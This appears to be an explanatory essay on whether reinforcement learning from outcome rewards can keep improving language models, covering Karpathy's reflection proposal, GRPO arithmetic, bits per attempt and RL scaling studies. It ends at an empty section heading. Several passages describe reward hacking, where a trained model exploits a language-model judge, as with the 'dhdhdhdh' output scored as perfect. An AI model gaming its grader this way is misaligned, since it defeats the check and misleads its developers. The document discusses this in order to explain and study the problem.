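# Is reinforcement learning from outcome rewards enough for AI to keep improving, or is learning by reflection missing?

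## Where does the question come from, and what does it ask?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by letting it try things and scoring the results. Since late 2024, AI companies have relied heavily on it to improve large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics or programming problem. A checker scores the result, and the training procedure then makes everything the model did in that attempt slightly more or less likely, depending on the score. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (June 2025), Dylan Patel and AJ credited the method with the rapid progress of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

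In July 2025 Andrej Karpathy posted on X about how far reinforcement learning could go. Karpathy is a founding member of OpenAI and a former Tesla researcher. In May 2026 he joined the team at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, that runs the first stage of model training (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026). In the post, he expected reinforcement learning to keep yielding gains, but not to be "the full story". He argued that people get better at most intellectual tasks by reviewing what they did, working out what went well and badly, and keeping the lesson, and that language models had no counterpart to this.

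### Weights, context and the stages of training

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights are the numbers inside it that change during training and stay fixed in ordinary use. Its context is the text it is working from, which includes the instructions, the user's question and whatever the model has written so far. The context disappears when the session ends, unless somebody saves it. Something in the context, such as a worked example, can improve the model's performance on a task without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

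Much of the argument depends on the difference between holding information in a model's weights and holding it in the context. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy compared knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the context to working memory. A model that answers questions about a book from its weights will be roughly right, but it will do much better with the chapter in its context. Patel gave rough figures for the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its weights have room for only about 0.07 bits per training token, while it stores around 320 kilobytes for each token of context, about 35 million times as much. These figures compare storage space, and much of the 320 kilobytes may be useless, but they illustrate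 why a model can draw on text in its context so much more easily.

Training comes in stages, starting with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, much of it from the internet. Karpathy told Patel that the model picks up knowledge in this stage and, separately, develops general problem-solving machinery, including in-context learning. A freshly pretrained model is still hard to use. It is often bad at stopping when it should, according to PyTorch, the project behind a widely used AI software library. Supervised fine-tuning deals with this by training the model further to imitate chosen examples, such as well-conducted conversations.

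Reinforcement learning usually follows. An attempt, or rollout, is one complete try at a task, from the first token to the final answer or action. The reward is the attempt's score. An outcome reward is a single score given at the end, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the most important current version, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program or a known answer determines whether the attempt succeeded. The technical notes *reinforcement learning* describe one round as generating attempts, scoring them and adjusting the weights so that higher-scoring attempts become more likely. Training repeats this round many times.

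The last term is S-curve, a pattern of progress that starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off as a method reaches its limits. A field can keep advancing through several S-curves if somebody finds a new method before gains from the old one level off.

### What Karpathy claimed

The July post is short, and it contains several claims that a reader could accept or reject separately.

Karpathy was optimistic about further gains because a program that checks answers can score any number of attempts, whereas in supervised fine-tuning somebody has to supply each example to imitate. He had been more doubtful in August 2024, when he wrote that nobody had yet convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain and at scale, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. By December 2025 he was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training, in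 a review of the year that Willison (2025) also excerpted. Models trained this way had begun to break problems into intermediate steps and to switch back and forth between strategies without being shown how. Some time after the July post, Karpathy announced that he was "bearish" on reinforcement learning in the long term. He still rated it above supervised fine-tuning and expected its use to "continue to grow substantially", according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*.

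Karpathy's doubt was about how training uses the score. He gave Patel the example of a model that attempts a mathematics problem a hundred times and gets the correct answer three times. Training then raises the probability of every token in those three attempts, including the wrong turns the model took before it found the solution. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long piece of work yields only one number, which training spreads over all of it. The problem seems worse for longer tasks, since a model that works on a program for three hours gets a single score, just like a model that spends a minute on a sum, but its score is spread over far more steps.

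The alternative is to score each step, but Karpathy said nobody knows how to do that automatically and reliably. A final answer can simply be compared with the correct one. Scoring a partial solution takes judgement, so laboratories use another language model as the judge. Because that model has billions of weights, it will give high scores to many kinds of wrong solution, and reinforcement learning is very good at finding them. In one training run he described, the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The solutions started sensibly and then trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", a string that the judge rated as certainly correct. Developers can add that string to the judge's training data as a wrong answer, but the retrained judge will still give high scores to other wrong solutions.

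Karpathy also compared reinforcement learning with how people learn. He said that no person would make hundreds of attempts at one problem, and that a person who finds the solution reviews which parts went well and which did not. In his view, people learn far more from each attempt this way than they could from a single score. He went further with Patel and doubted that people use reinforcement learning for problem-solving at all, as opposed to motor skills like throwing a ball through a hoop. He offered this as an impression of how learning feels, without psychological evidence, and it is probably the most likely of his claims to be wrong.

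He also thought there were more S-curves to find, some possibly specific to language models. Reinforcement learning became well known through programs that played Atari video games. Those programs couldn't write down a lesson in words or use it later through in-context learning. Language models can do both, so past results from reinforcement learning in games and robotics may be a poor guide to what is possible with them.

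### The sketched algorithm

Karpathy outlined how a machine might learn by review. The steps are these:

1. The model makes several attempts at one task.
2. All the attempts go into a single context, each with the reward it earned.
3. A prompt asks the model to review them: what went well, what went badly, what to try next time. The model condenses its review into a lesson, a short piece of reusable advice.
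4. The lesson goes into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation, or into a larger store of lessons.
5. Later, optionally, further training distils the lesson into the weights, so that the model acts on it without having the text in front of it.

He likened the last step to sleep, and to the way a skill becomes second nature.

Karpathy's sketch has the same first step as ordinary reinforcement learning and keeps the reward, but uses it differently. In RLVR, the score directly sets the size and direction of a change to the weights. (GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, compares each attempt's score with the average of its group.) In Karpathy's sketch, the score is evidence that the model reads alongside the attempts and has to explain. If two attempts agree for twenty lines and then diverge, and only one succeeds, a good review can point to line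 twenty-one, but nothing in the sketch guards against a bad review pointing to the wrong line with equal confidence. Karpathy said the sketch had many blanks to fill in.

Karpathy's example of a lesson was about counting the r's in "strawberry". Language models were notorious for getting this wrong, partly because they receive words as tokens rather than individual letters. Anthropic had patched the problem by hand. Claude 3.7's system prompt, from February 2025, included an instruction to think step by step when counting letters and to count explicitly "by assigning a number to each" (Willison, 2025, *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*). Step 3 should produce this sort of text. But an engineer wrote this instruction after watching the model fail, and Karpathy wanted to know how a model could arrive at it through its own practice.

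People then appear to have carried out the rest of the algorithm. Anthropic dropped the instruction from Claude 4's system prompt in May 2025, and Willison found that the new model counted the letters correctly without it, both in the chat app and through the API, which does not use the published system prompt. *Comparing system prompts across Claude versions* (2025) says that Anthropic had "almost certainly" trained the behaviour in through reinforcement learning. This is an inference from how the model behaved, and pretraining may also have contributed, since by 2025 the internet was full of discussions about counting the letters in "strawberry". Meanwhile, Anthropic had added a new hand-written fix to the prompt, telling Claude not to open its replies with flattery.

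A less encouraging example from the same episode is a second instruction in Claude 3.7's prompt, to quote every premise of a classic puzzle before solving it in case the puzzle was a disguised variant. Anthropic removed that instruction too. Willison then gave Claude Sonnet 4 a riddle about how a surgeon, explicitly described as a boy's father, can call the boy his son. The model replied that the boy must have two fathers. Restoring the instruction did not help, so a sensible lesson can fail to change what a model does.

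Lessons also take up space in the model's context. Claude 4's system prompt, including its tool descriptions, was about 23,000 tokens long, more than 11 percent of the available context. A system that added a paragraph for every mistake would soon have little space left for the work, which is the practical reason for the distillation step.

### "System prompt learning"

The July sketch developed a proposal that Karpathy had made in May 2025, which Wang (2025) reproduced at length in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*. Karpathy wrote that pretraining is for knowledge and that fine-tuning, whether supervised or by reinforcement, is for habitual behaviour. Both change the model's weights. A lot of human learning feels to him more like editing a system prompt. You hit a problem, figure something out and remember it in fairly explicit terms for the next time. He called the missing method "system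 prompt learning". Its set-up would resemble reinforcement learning, but the model would learn by editing a text, in effect writing itself a book on how to solve problems.

He compared existing models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories, except that nobody had given the models a notepad. ChatGPT's memory feature was a primitive start, but it stored facts about individual users, and he wanted general strategies. He also claimed the method would need much less data, because a review guided by knowledge carries far more information than a single number. In May he thought this kind of problem-solving knowledge should not go into the weights through reinforcement learning, "or least not immediately/exclusively". He left open how the edits should work, whether a model could learn to make better ones, and how knowledge should move from explicit text into habit.

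Others quickly took up the idea. Hugging Face's *System Prompt Learning* presents an early open-source version, and many systems that write their own lessons have followed. In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that he kept seeing papers along these lines, though he had mostly read only the abstracts. He said none had convincingly shown the idea working in full generality at the scale of a leading lab, but added that the labs are secretive, "so who knows what they're doing now."

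### Three ways to read "the full story"

People who argue over whether reinforcement learning is enough are often arguing about different things.

Some people ask whether models will keep improving if companies put ten or a hundred times more computing power into the same method, or whether the gains will level off. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that reinforcement learning scales "surprisingly poorly" and that most of its benefit comes from letting models think for longer. Measurements can settle this dispute, at least for the range of computing power that someone has tried.

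Others care about efficiency. A method might improve models without limit and still waste most of what each attempt could teach. Karpathy's straw comparison is a complaint of this sort, and how much it matters depends on the time and compute each attempt takes. A model can quickly make a hundred attempts at a short mathematics problem, so the waste hardly matters. Patel's example was a founder who learns only after ten years whether her business has succeeded. She has gained a great deal of experience along the way, but nobody could run her decade a hundred times to find out which decisions to reinforce. Efficiency also affects whether gains continue, because budgets are finite. If a method needs ever more attempts for each improvement, the improvements will eventually cost more than they are worth, even if the method still works.

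The remaining dispute is whether outcome rewards can improve a model at every kind of task or only at those where success is easy to check. In his 2024 post, Karpathy asked how anyone would give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. The dispute also covers skills that nobody thought to train. By December 2025, companies were building practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or Excel. Dwarkesh Patel described a dilemma in this approach in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). If models will soon learn on the job as people do, training all these skills in advance is pointless. Otherwise, every skill a job requires has to be trained beforehand, and jobs are full of small local skills that no company would build an environment for.

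People who agree that something is missing disagree about whether it is reflection. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed want agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that an agent must keep updating its picture of the world because the world is so much more complex than the agent. They also call synthetic data, meaning training material that machines generate, "a big mistake". That would presumably include a model's written review of its own work if it were used for training, so Sutton and Javed could accept all of Karpathy's complaints about models that stop learning and still reject his remedy.

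## How does a model learn from an outcome reward, and how much does each attempt teach it?

Karpathy's complaint is about how training turns the score into a change to the weights. Much of the published work on RLVR does this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. In this field, a "policy" is a model that acts. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used it to train the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

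### One round of GRPO

1. The model makes a group of attempts at one task. DeepSeek used 64 attempts per question in the earlier work and 16 in the later.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward, here 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group. The result is the attempt's advantage:

   advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

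4. Every token in the attempt receives that same advantage.
5. Training changes the weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, in proportion to its size.

In symbols, the last step tries to maximise the average, over all attempts and tokens, of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD

A is the advantage, the only term that depends on the reward. ρ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it, so it starts at 1. Once ρ has moved more than ε from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, clipping stops A from changing that token's probability any further. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting. Clipping and the penalty both limit how much the model changes.

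Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation, about 0.43, to get +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's score, so a false start in a successful attempt is rewarded as much as the decisive idea, and sound reasoning in a failed attempt is penalized as much as the mistake that followed it. GRPO does not address credit assignment within an attempt, which is the problem of working out which steps caused the result.

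Training on several attempts at once corrects more mistakes than Karpathy's complaint about reinforced wrong turns suggests. A wrong turn in a successful attempt will often appear in failed ones too, and training on those discourages it. Say a wrong turn occurs in one of the two successes and five of the six failures. Before the division, its total is 0.75 − 5 × 0.25 = −0.5, so the model becomes less likely to repeat it. If it occurs in one success and three failures, the total is zero. The total is positive only if the wrong turn is more common among the successes than among the failures. If by chance it occurs in both successes and three of the six failures, the total is +0.75, and training does reinforce a mistake. This is a simplification, since a model rarely words a wrong turn the same way twice. With more attempts, mistakes are less often reinforced by chance, but the improvement is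 slow. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so halving it takes four times as many.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves a general version of this. With pass/fail rewards, and leaving the brakes aside, the update for one task takes the average direction that makes the successes more likely, subtracts the average direction that makes the failures more likely, and multiplies the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Whatever the successes and failures have in common cancels out. If k of G attempts succeed, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which is largest when half the attempts succeed.

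The update is zero when every attempt in a group gets the same score. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the weights don't move. The same happens if all eight succeed. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts will all get the same score with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, and found that 44 percent of groups of eight would contribute nothing. A variant of GRPO called DAPO discards these groups and samples more. Larger groups also help, but they take more compute. For a problem the model solves half the time, 11 attempts give, on average, 95 percent of the update that a very large group would give. For a problem it solves 5 percent of the time, reaching 95 percent takes 69 attempts.

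Karpathy saw an extreme case years earlier at OpenAI, when he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, as part of a project called Universe. The agent had no pretrained language model, and random clicking almost never earned a reward. He told Patel that a team could "burn a forest computing" that way and never get a working agent.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes removing two divisions from GRPO's original formula, one by the standard deviation and one by the length of the attempt. Dividing by length gives each token of a long failed attempt a smaller penalty than each token of a short one. In an experiment on a model with 1.5 billion weights, removing both divisions made wrong answers substantially shorter. This suggests that the formula caused some of the lengthening that people had attributed to the emergence of reasoning.

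The case against dividing by the standard deviation is less clear. With the division, a problem that the model solves once in eight attempts affects the update about 66 percent as much as one it solves four times in eight. Without the division, it has only 44 percent as much effect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that removing the division therefore gives less weight to rare successes on hard questions, which may be the ones worth learning from. Either way, the reward still shows only whether each attempt passed or failed.

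### How much information a pass or fail carries

A result cannot carry more information than the uncertainty it removes. If a model passes with probability p, seeing it pass removes log₂(1/p) bits of uncertainty, and seeing it fail removes log₂(1/(1 − p)). Averaging the two by how often they happen gives the limit:

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

This is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50 percent, 0.81 bits at 25 percent and 0.08 bits at 1 percent. The formula does not depend on the length of the attempt, so the eight attempts in the example provide at most 6.5 bits in total, whether each is 50 tokens long or 50,000.

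Dwarkesh Patel's essay *bits per sample* compares this with supervised training, which includes pretraining, for an answer one token long. Supervised training shows the model the correct token, which carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The worse the model, the more information it gets. Suppose an untrained model has to complete "The sky is" and gives "blue" a probability of 0.001 percent. Supervised training shows it the answer right away, which provides 16.6 bits. In reinforcement learning, the model has to guess "blue" itself, which will take about 100,000 tries.

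| Pass rate | Most bits from a pass or fail | Bits from seeing the answer | Chance that eight attempts all score the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 25% | 0.81 | 2 | 10% |
| 5% | 0.29 | 4.3 | 66% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 | 92% |
| 0.001% | 0.0002 | 16.6 | 99.99% |

Patel adds that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes roughly the same amount of computing, if the usual scaling laws hold. A model that learned from pass/fail results alone would then spend nearly all its training with a very low pass rate. That is a good reason to pretrain first and to order tasks by difficulty so that the pass rate stays near 50 percent. Patel thinks self-play worked so well in games because an opponent of about equal strength keeps the chance of winning near 50 percent.

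Real attempts are much longer than one token and earn only one reward, whereas supervised training gets a signal at every token. Toby Ord estimates the difference in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A token of pretraining text can supply up to 16 bits of information at the start of training and about 3 for most of the run. An attempt at a hard reasoning problem takes more than 10,000 tokens and supplies at most one bit, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that would take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that each attempt takes a million tokens, which lowers the figure another hundredfold.

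Ord stresses that these numbers are upper limits, and a model may learn far less. That applies to pretraining too, perhaps more so. By Patel's figures, Llama 3's weights can store only about 0.07 bits per training token, so most of those 3 bits cannot have stayed in the model. Using 0.07 bits instead of 3 reduces the gap for a 10,000-token attempt from 30,000-fold to about 700-fold, which is still large. The result depends on the model, since a similar check on GPT-4 gave Ord about 3 bits of storage per token.

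The method still works. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a pretrained base model using only reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the run had 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. With at most one bit per attempt, the checkers supplied no more than 5.3 million bits, or two thirds of a megabyte, not counting a separate score for formatting. During the run, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

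### Why so few bits can go so far

Ord concedes that some bits are worth more than others. Success at a task is nearly always worth knowing about, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little. Pretraining uses its bits to predict both. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that labels itself "speculative", builds on this difference. It argues that the single bit from an attempt is all signal because it concerns exactly what the developers want, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text is noise for any one task.

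*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) argues that if a model makes k attempts at a task, it gets at most k bits of useful information, however much text it produces. The rewards also help the model find that information in the text, because features that matter for success correlate with the reward and irrelevant ones don't. A worked solution has no reward to separate the two, so a model trained to imitate it has to absorb all of it, including the author's habits of phrasing.

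The blog post offers limited evidence, reporting that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains within ten training steps and beats repeated fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts, even though fine-tuning gets a signal from every token. I think the ten-step result is weak evidence, since ten steps at DeepSeek's batch size contain 5,120 attempts.

The comparison with fine-tuning is more interesting, but it has another possible explanation. Fine-tuning on successes discards the failures, so it can't cancel out what successes and failures have in common. It may do worse because it lacks this contrast, rather than because its objective is less well aimed.

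Even on this account, reinforcement learning has few bits to learn from. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts that it can only make changes that are a few bits away from what the pretrained model already does, and that it could never teach a model language from scratch. Ord suspects that the shortage of bits also makes the improvements narrower. Pretraining improved models at thousands of things nobody was aiming for, whereas a few bits about mathematics may improve mathematics and not much else.

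In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel partly revises the earlier essay and suggests that learning little per attempt "may be a good thing", because training then changes only what the outcome requires and overwrites less of what the model knows. Patel gives no measurements, but DeepSeek's results can be used for a rough check. *DeepSeek-R1* lists scores for the pretrained base and R1-Zero on seven tests of general knowledge, reading and language. After those 10,400 steps, R1-Zero scored higher than the base on six and slightly lower on the seventh (85.6 against 86.2). On a test of short factual questions, the score rose from 20.1 to 30.3.

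So the run did not wipe out the model's general knowledge, though longer reasoning at test time could hide some losses. The scores also don't show that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning would have, because DeepSeek did not fine-tune the same base model for a matched comparison. R1-Zero also began to mix English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning, though the reward did not require it. This counts against the idea that training changes only what it has to. When DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly.

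### Spreading the credit over the steps

The one-bit limit applies to a single pass/fail score. It is a design choice and not a law of reinforcement learning, as the blog post *sft v rl* (2025) points out, and a score for every token would raise the limit in proportion to the length of the attempt. (Self-distillation gets a signal at every token in a different way, without scores.)

In theory, feedback on each step could help enormously. Suppose a combination lock has ten wheels of ten digits each. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, finding the combination can take ten billion tries. If each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, a hundred tries are enough. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves something similar for language models. In the worst case, for any method that uses only outcome rewards, the number of rewards needed to improve much on the base model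 may grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Checking the answer so far after each token reduces that dependence on length. Outcome rewards work better in practice than in the worst case because a good base model already answers correctly some of the time.

An older way to spread credit across steps is to train a value model, a second network that estimates from a partial attempt how likely it is to succeed. If the estimate drops sharply after a certain step, that step was probably a mistake. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the algorithm that GRPO simplified, uses a value model. But the value model is usually about as large as the model in training, so it takes a lot of memory and compute, and *DeepSeek-R1* argues that success gets harder to predict as reasoning gets longer. A reasoning model often writes something wrong and corrects it a page later, so a mistake in a partial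 attempt is weak evidence that the final answer will be wrong. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO at its usual setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but it nearly caught up when tuned to rely on the actual outcome instead of the value model's estimates along the way.

The other approach is to score each step directly with a process reward model, a network trained to judge steps. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that normalises these step scores across the group, then gives each token the sum of the scores for its own step and all later ones. Suppose the four steps of an attempt have normalised scores of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Their tokens get 0, −1, −2 and −1. The third step, where the reasoning went wrong, gets the largest penalty, as it should. But the second step also gets −1, even though its own score was +1, because its total includes the bad steps that followed.

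DeepSeek tried process reward models again for R1 and gave them up, for reasons close to Karpathy's. In general reasoning, a single step is hard to define and its correctness is hard to check. Automatic labels were not good enough, and people cannot label as many steps as training needs. The model in training also learned to exploit the judge, and retraining the judge took more computing and complicated the process. According to Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, many researchers had expected step-by-step scoring to be the way forward for mathematics and code, but scaling up simpler methods proved more successful.

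Interconnects is somewhat pessimistic that the simpler methods will work for attempts of a million tokens or more. Companies may not be training on attempts that long yet. OpenAI's Deep Research uses millions of tokens on a single query, but it seems to have been trained on the shorter tasks that make up a long one, with prompting to link them. If so, its developers avoided the worst of the inefficiency Ord calculated, because they never used a single score for the whole job.

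### Why training defeats a model judge

Reinforcement learning moves a model towards the answers that its judge overrates, so a judge that is right about 99 out of 100 ordinary answers may still not be good enough to train against.

GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose a judge scores eight worthless attempts, giving seven of them 0.70 and one 0.72 because it contains some odd phrase. The higher-scoring attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get among seven wrong ones. The next batch contains the phrase more often, and the model starts to produce stronger versions of it. Repeated steps like this can end in something like the "dhdhdhdh" that Karpathy's judge rated as perfect.

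Karpathy told Patel that training against a model judge may work for ten or twenty steps but not for a hundred or a thousand. DeepSeek got somewhat further with R1, using model judges to score helpfulness and safety, which no program can check. It used them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because with longer use the model might learn to exploit them. *DeepSeek-R1* reports one run in which the helpfulness judge's scores kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

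Karpathy thinks retraining the judge on each new trick probably makes the next trick harder to find, though he isn't sure. DeepSeek had more success when the judge only compared the model's answer with a known correct one. This worked well for answers of a phrase or a sentence, but not for long-form writing, which has no single correct answer.

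## Do the gains continue as more computing power goes into reinforcement learning?

In most published experiments the gains continue, but each further gain takes much more computing power ("compute"). Typically, a tenfold increase in compute raises a model's test score by a few percentage points, and the next tenfold increase raises it by the same amount or less. Researchers disagree about whether the gains eventually stop, and about how soon they will become too expensive for companies to pursue.

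### A curve that levels off

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, made the first large attempt to measure this. Working largely at Meta, they spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) training models, mostly on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They wanted a formula that would predict the later part of a training run from the earlier part, and they settled on this one:

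R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R(C) is the model's pass rate after that much training, on problems kept out of its training. R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that R(C) approaches as C grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. B controls how abruptly the gain arrives. The higher B is, the more of the gain comes close to C_mid. The formula describes one model trained on one set of problems.

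Suppose a model's pass rate starts at 0.20 and has a ceiling of 0.61, with an exponent B of 1 and a midpoint of 5,000 GPU-hours. The pass rate will be about 0.41 after 5,000 GPU-hours, 0.57 after 50,000 and 0.61 after 500,000. Going from 500 to 5,000 hours adds about 17 percentage points, as does going from 5,000 to 50,000, but the next tenfold increase adds only about 3. Someone who stopped measuring at 50,000 hours would have seen two equal gains and might well have expected a third.

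In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half, leaving out the first 1,500 hours, and got a ceiling of 0.645. The second half of the run followed the prediction closely. Refitting the curve to the whole run raised the ceiling only to 0.655, within the error margin of about 0.02 that they estimated by repeating a smaller run three times. They had similar success predicting the progress of a much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, up to 45,000 GPU-hours from the first 16,000.

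The forecast depended heavily on the choice of formula. When the team fitted a power law, which researchers usually use to describe pretraining, to the same first half of the long run, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve everything. The real curve was flattening out near 0.65. Still, doubling the compute is a fairly easy test of a forecast. In the worked example, going from 50,000 to 100,000 hours adds less than two points, so a forecast of almost no change would have looked good too.

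### The ceiling depends on the recipe

Part of the study compared recipes, meaning combinations of algorithm, settings and ways of choosing problems. One of the largest improvements came from more precise arithmetic. Large training runs use one program to generate attempts and another to update the weights, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. These mismatches distort the ratio ρ in GRPO's formula, and therefore the update. When Khatri and colleagues made both programs use more precise numbers in the model's last layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

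The model, the problems and the reward were unchanged. A team that had seen only the first curve could have blamed the plateau at 0.52 on a limit of reinforcement learning, when rounding error caused it.

Other changes raised the ceiling as well. Replacing DAPO's formula for the update with a newer one, CISPO, helped a lot. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but led to a higher ceiling, and so did larger batches of problems. The better recipe can therefore look worse in a short trial. A slide from Khatri and colleagues' presentation at the 2026 ICLR conference reads, "Cannot fix a low-ceiling recipe by training for longer!" Three ways of handling GRPO's disputed division by the standard deviation gave similar results.

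However, when the team combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and then removed them one at a time, most of the variants ended up near the same ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they approached it. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model with the other options in place, though it still helped Scout. Several of the fixes probably correct the same instability, so a recipe needs some of them but not all.

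A plateau under a poor recipe is weak evidence of a limit on reinforcement learning in general. But if many good recipes level off at about the same place, the cause is more likely to be the model, its training problems or something else the recipes share. The model does matter. Scout outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found in a chess experiment that models with better pretraining reached higher scores after reinforcement learning.

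### Curves with no ceiling in sight

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, did not find a ceiling on compute. They used GRPO to train models from the Qwen2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Their measure was the failure rate, L, which is one minus the pass rate. For a model of a given size, it followed

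log L = E − k log C

where E is a constant and k is the model's learning efficiency. Every tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the failure rate by the same fraction. If k is 0.1, for instance, the fraction is about 0.79, so a failure rate of 50 percent falls to 40 percent and then to 32. Halving it takes about a thousand times the compute. The gains never stop under this formula, but they get expensive.

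Tan and colleagues do report "saturation", and it is easy to misread. It concerns k. Larger models learn more from each unit of compute, but this advantage grows more slowly above 32 billion weights, and their formula for k approaches a maximum:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

N is the number of weights, and N₀ is the size at which a model has half the maximum efficiency. Making the model bigger therefore speeds up its learning less and less, but this doesn't limit how much a model of fixed size can gain from more training. Early on, the 32-billion-weight model was ahead of the 72-billion one at equal compute, because a smaller model gets through more training steps with the same compute. The team had no larger Qwen2.5 model to check the trend on, but the same formula fitted Llama 3 models of 1 billion to 70 billion weights.

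Companies might run out of good problems before they run out of compute, which would limit how long training can go on. But the same study also found that repeating problems up to 25 times did no significant harm. At 100 repetitions, the models began to overfit, meaning they did better on the training problems but worse on new ones.

These gains were also narrow. Training on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests, from school arithmetic to competition problems, but barely changed scores on programming and science. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

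Tan and colleagues may have found no ceiling, where another team did, because they stopped before the curve bent, like the observer at 50,000 hours in the worked example. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether early results can show if a curve will level off. They trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning in two separate runs, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming. They fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps of each run: Khatri and colleagues' levelling curve, and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute and has no ceiling. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over those 200 steps.

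Then the team continued to step 350, almost doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. The two runs shared a base model and an algorithm, so the difference is a reason not to treat either shape as a law of reinforcement learning. The forecasts were also less reliable for programming and planning tests than for mathematics. Khatri and colleagues had mostly tested their forecasts on problems like those in the training set. Cheng and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of training, that both formulas approximate the same process over a limited range of compute, which would explain why both keep fitting so well.

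There is less evidence from large commercial models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that pass@1, the success rate of single attempts, and pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, both grew linearly with the logarithm of training steps. Scores on tasks outside the training set also rose smoothly. This is a company's launch announcement, and step counts can understate the computing power used if attempts get longer during training. But it shows the pattern in a much larger effort than a university could afford.

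Researchers can also forecast progress in games, within limits. For *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained agents in two game environments. They correctly predicted results at ten times the compute, then used their formulas to set up a run a hundred times larger. The average game score was hard to predict because it rose unevenly, but progress was smooth when they rated the agents like chess players, by which of two did better on the same level. In one of the games, the best agent size did not grow steadily with compute, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that such scaling laws exist for every environment.

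### Ord's exchange rate

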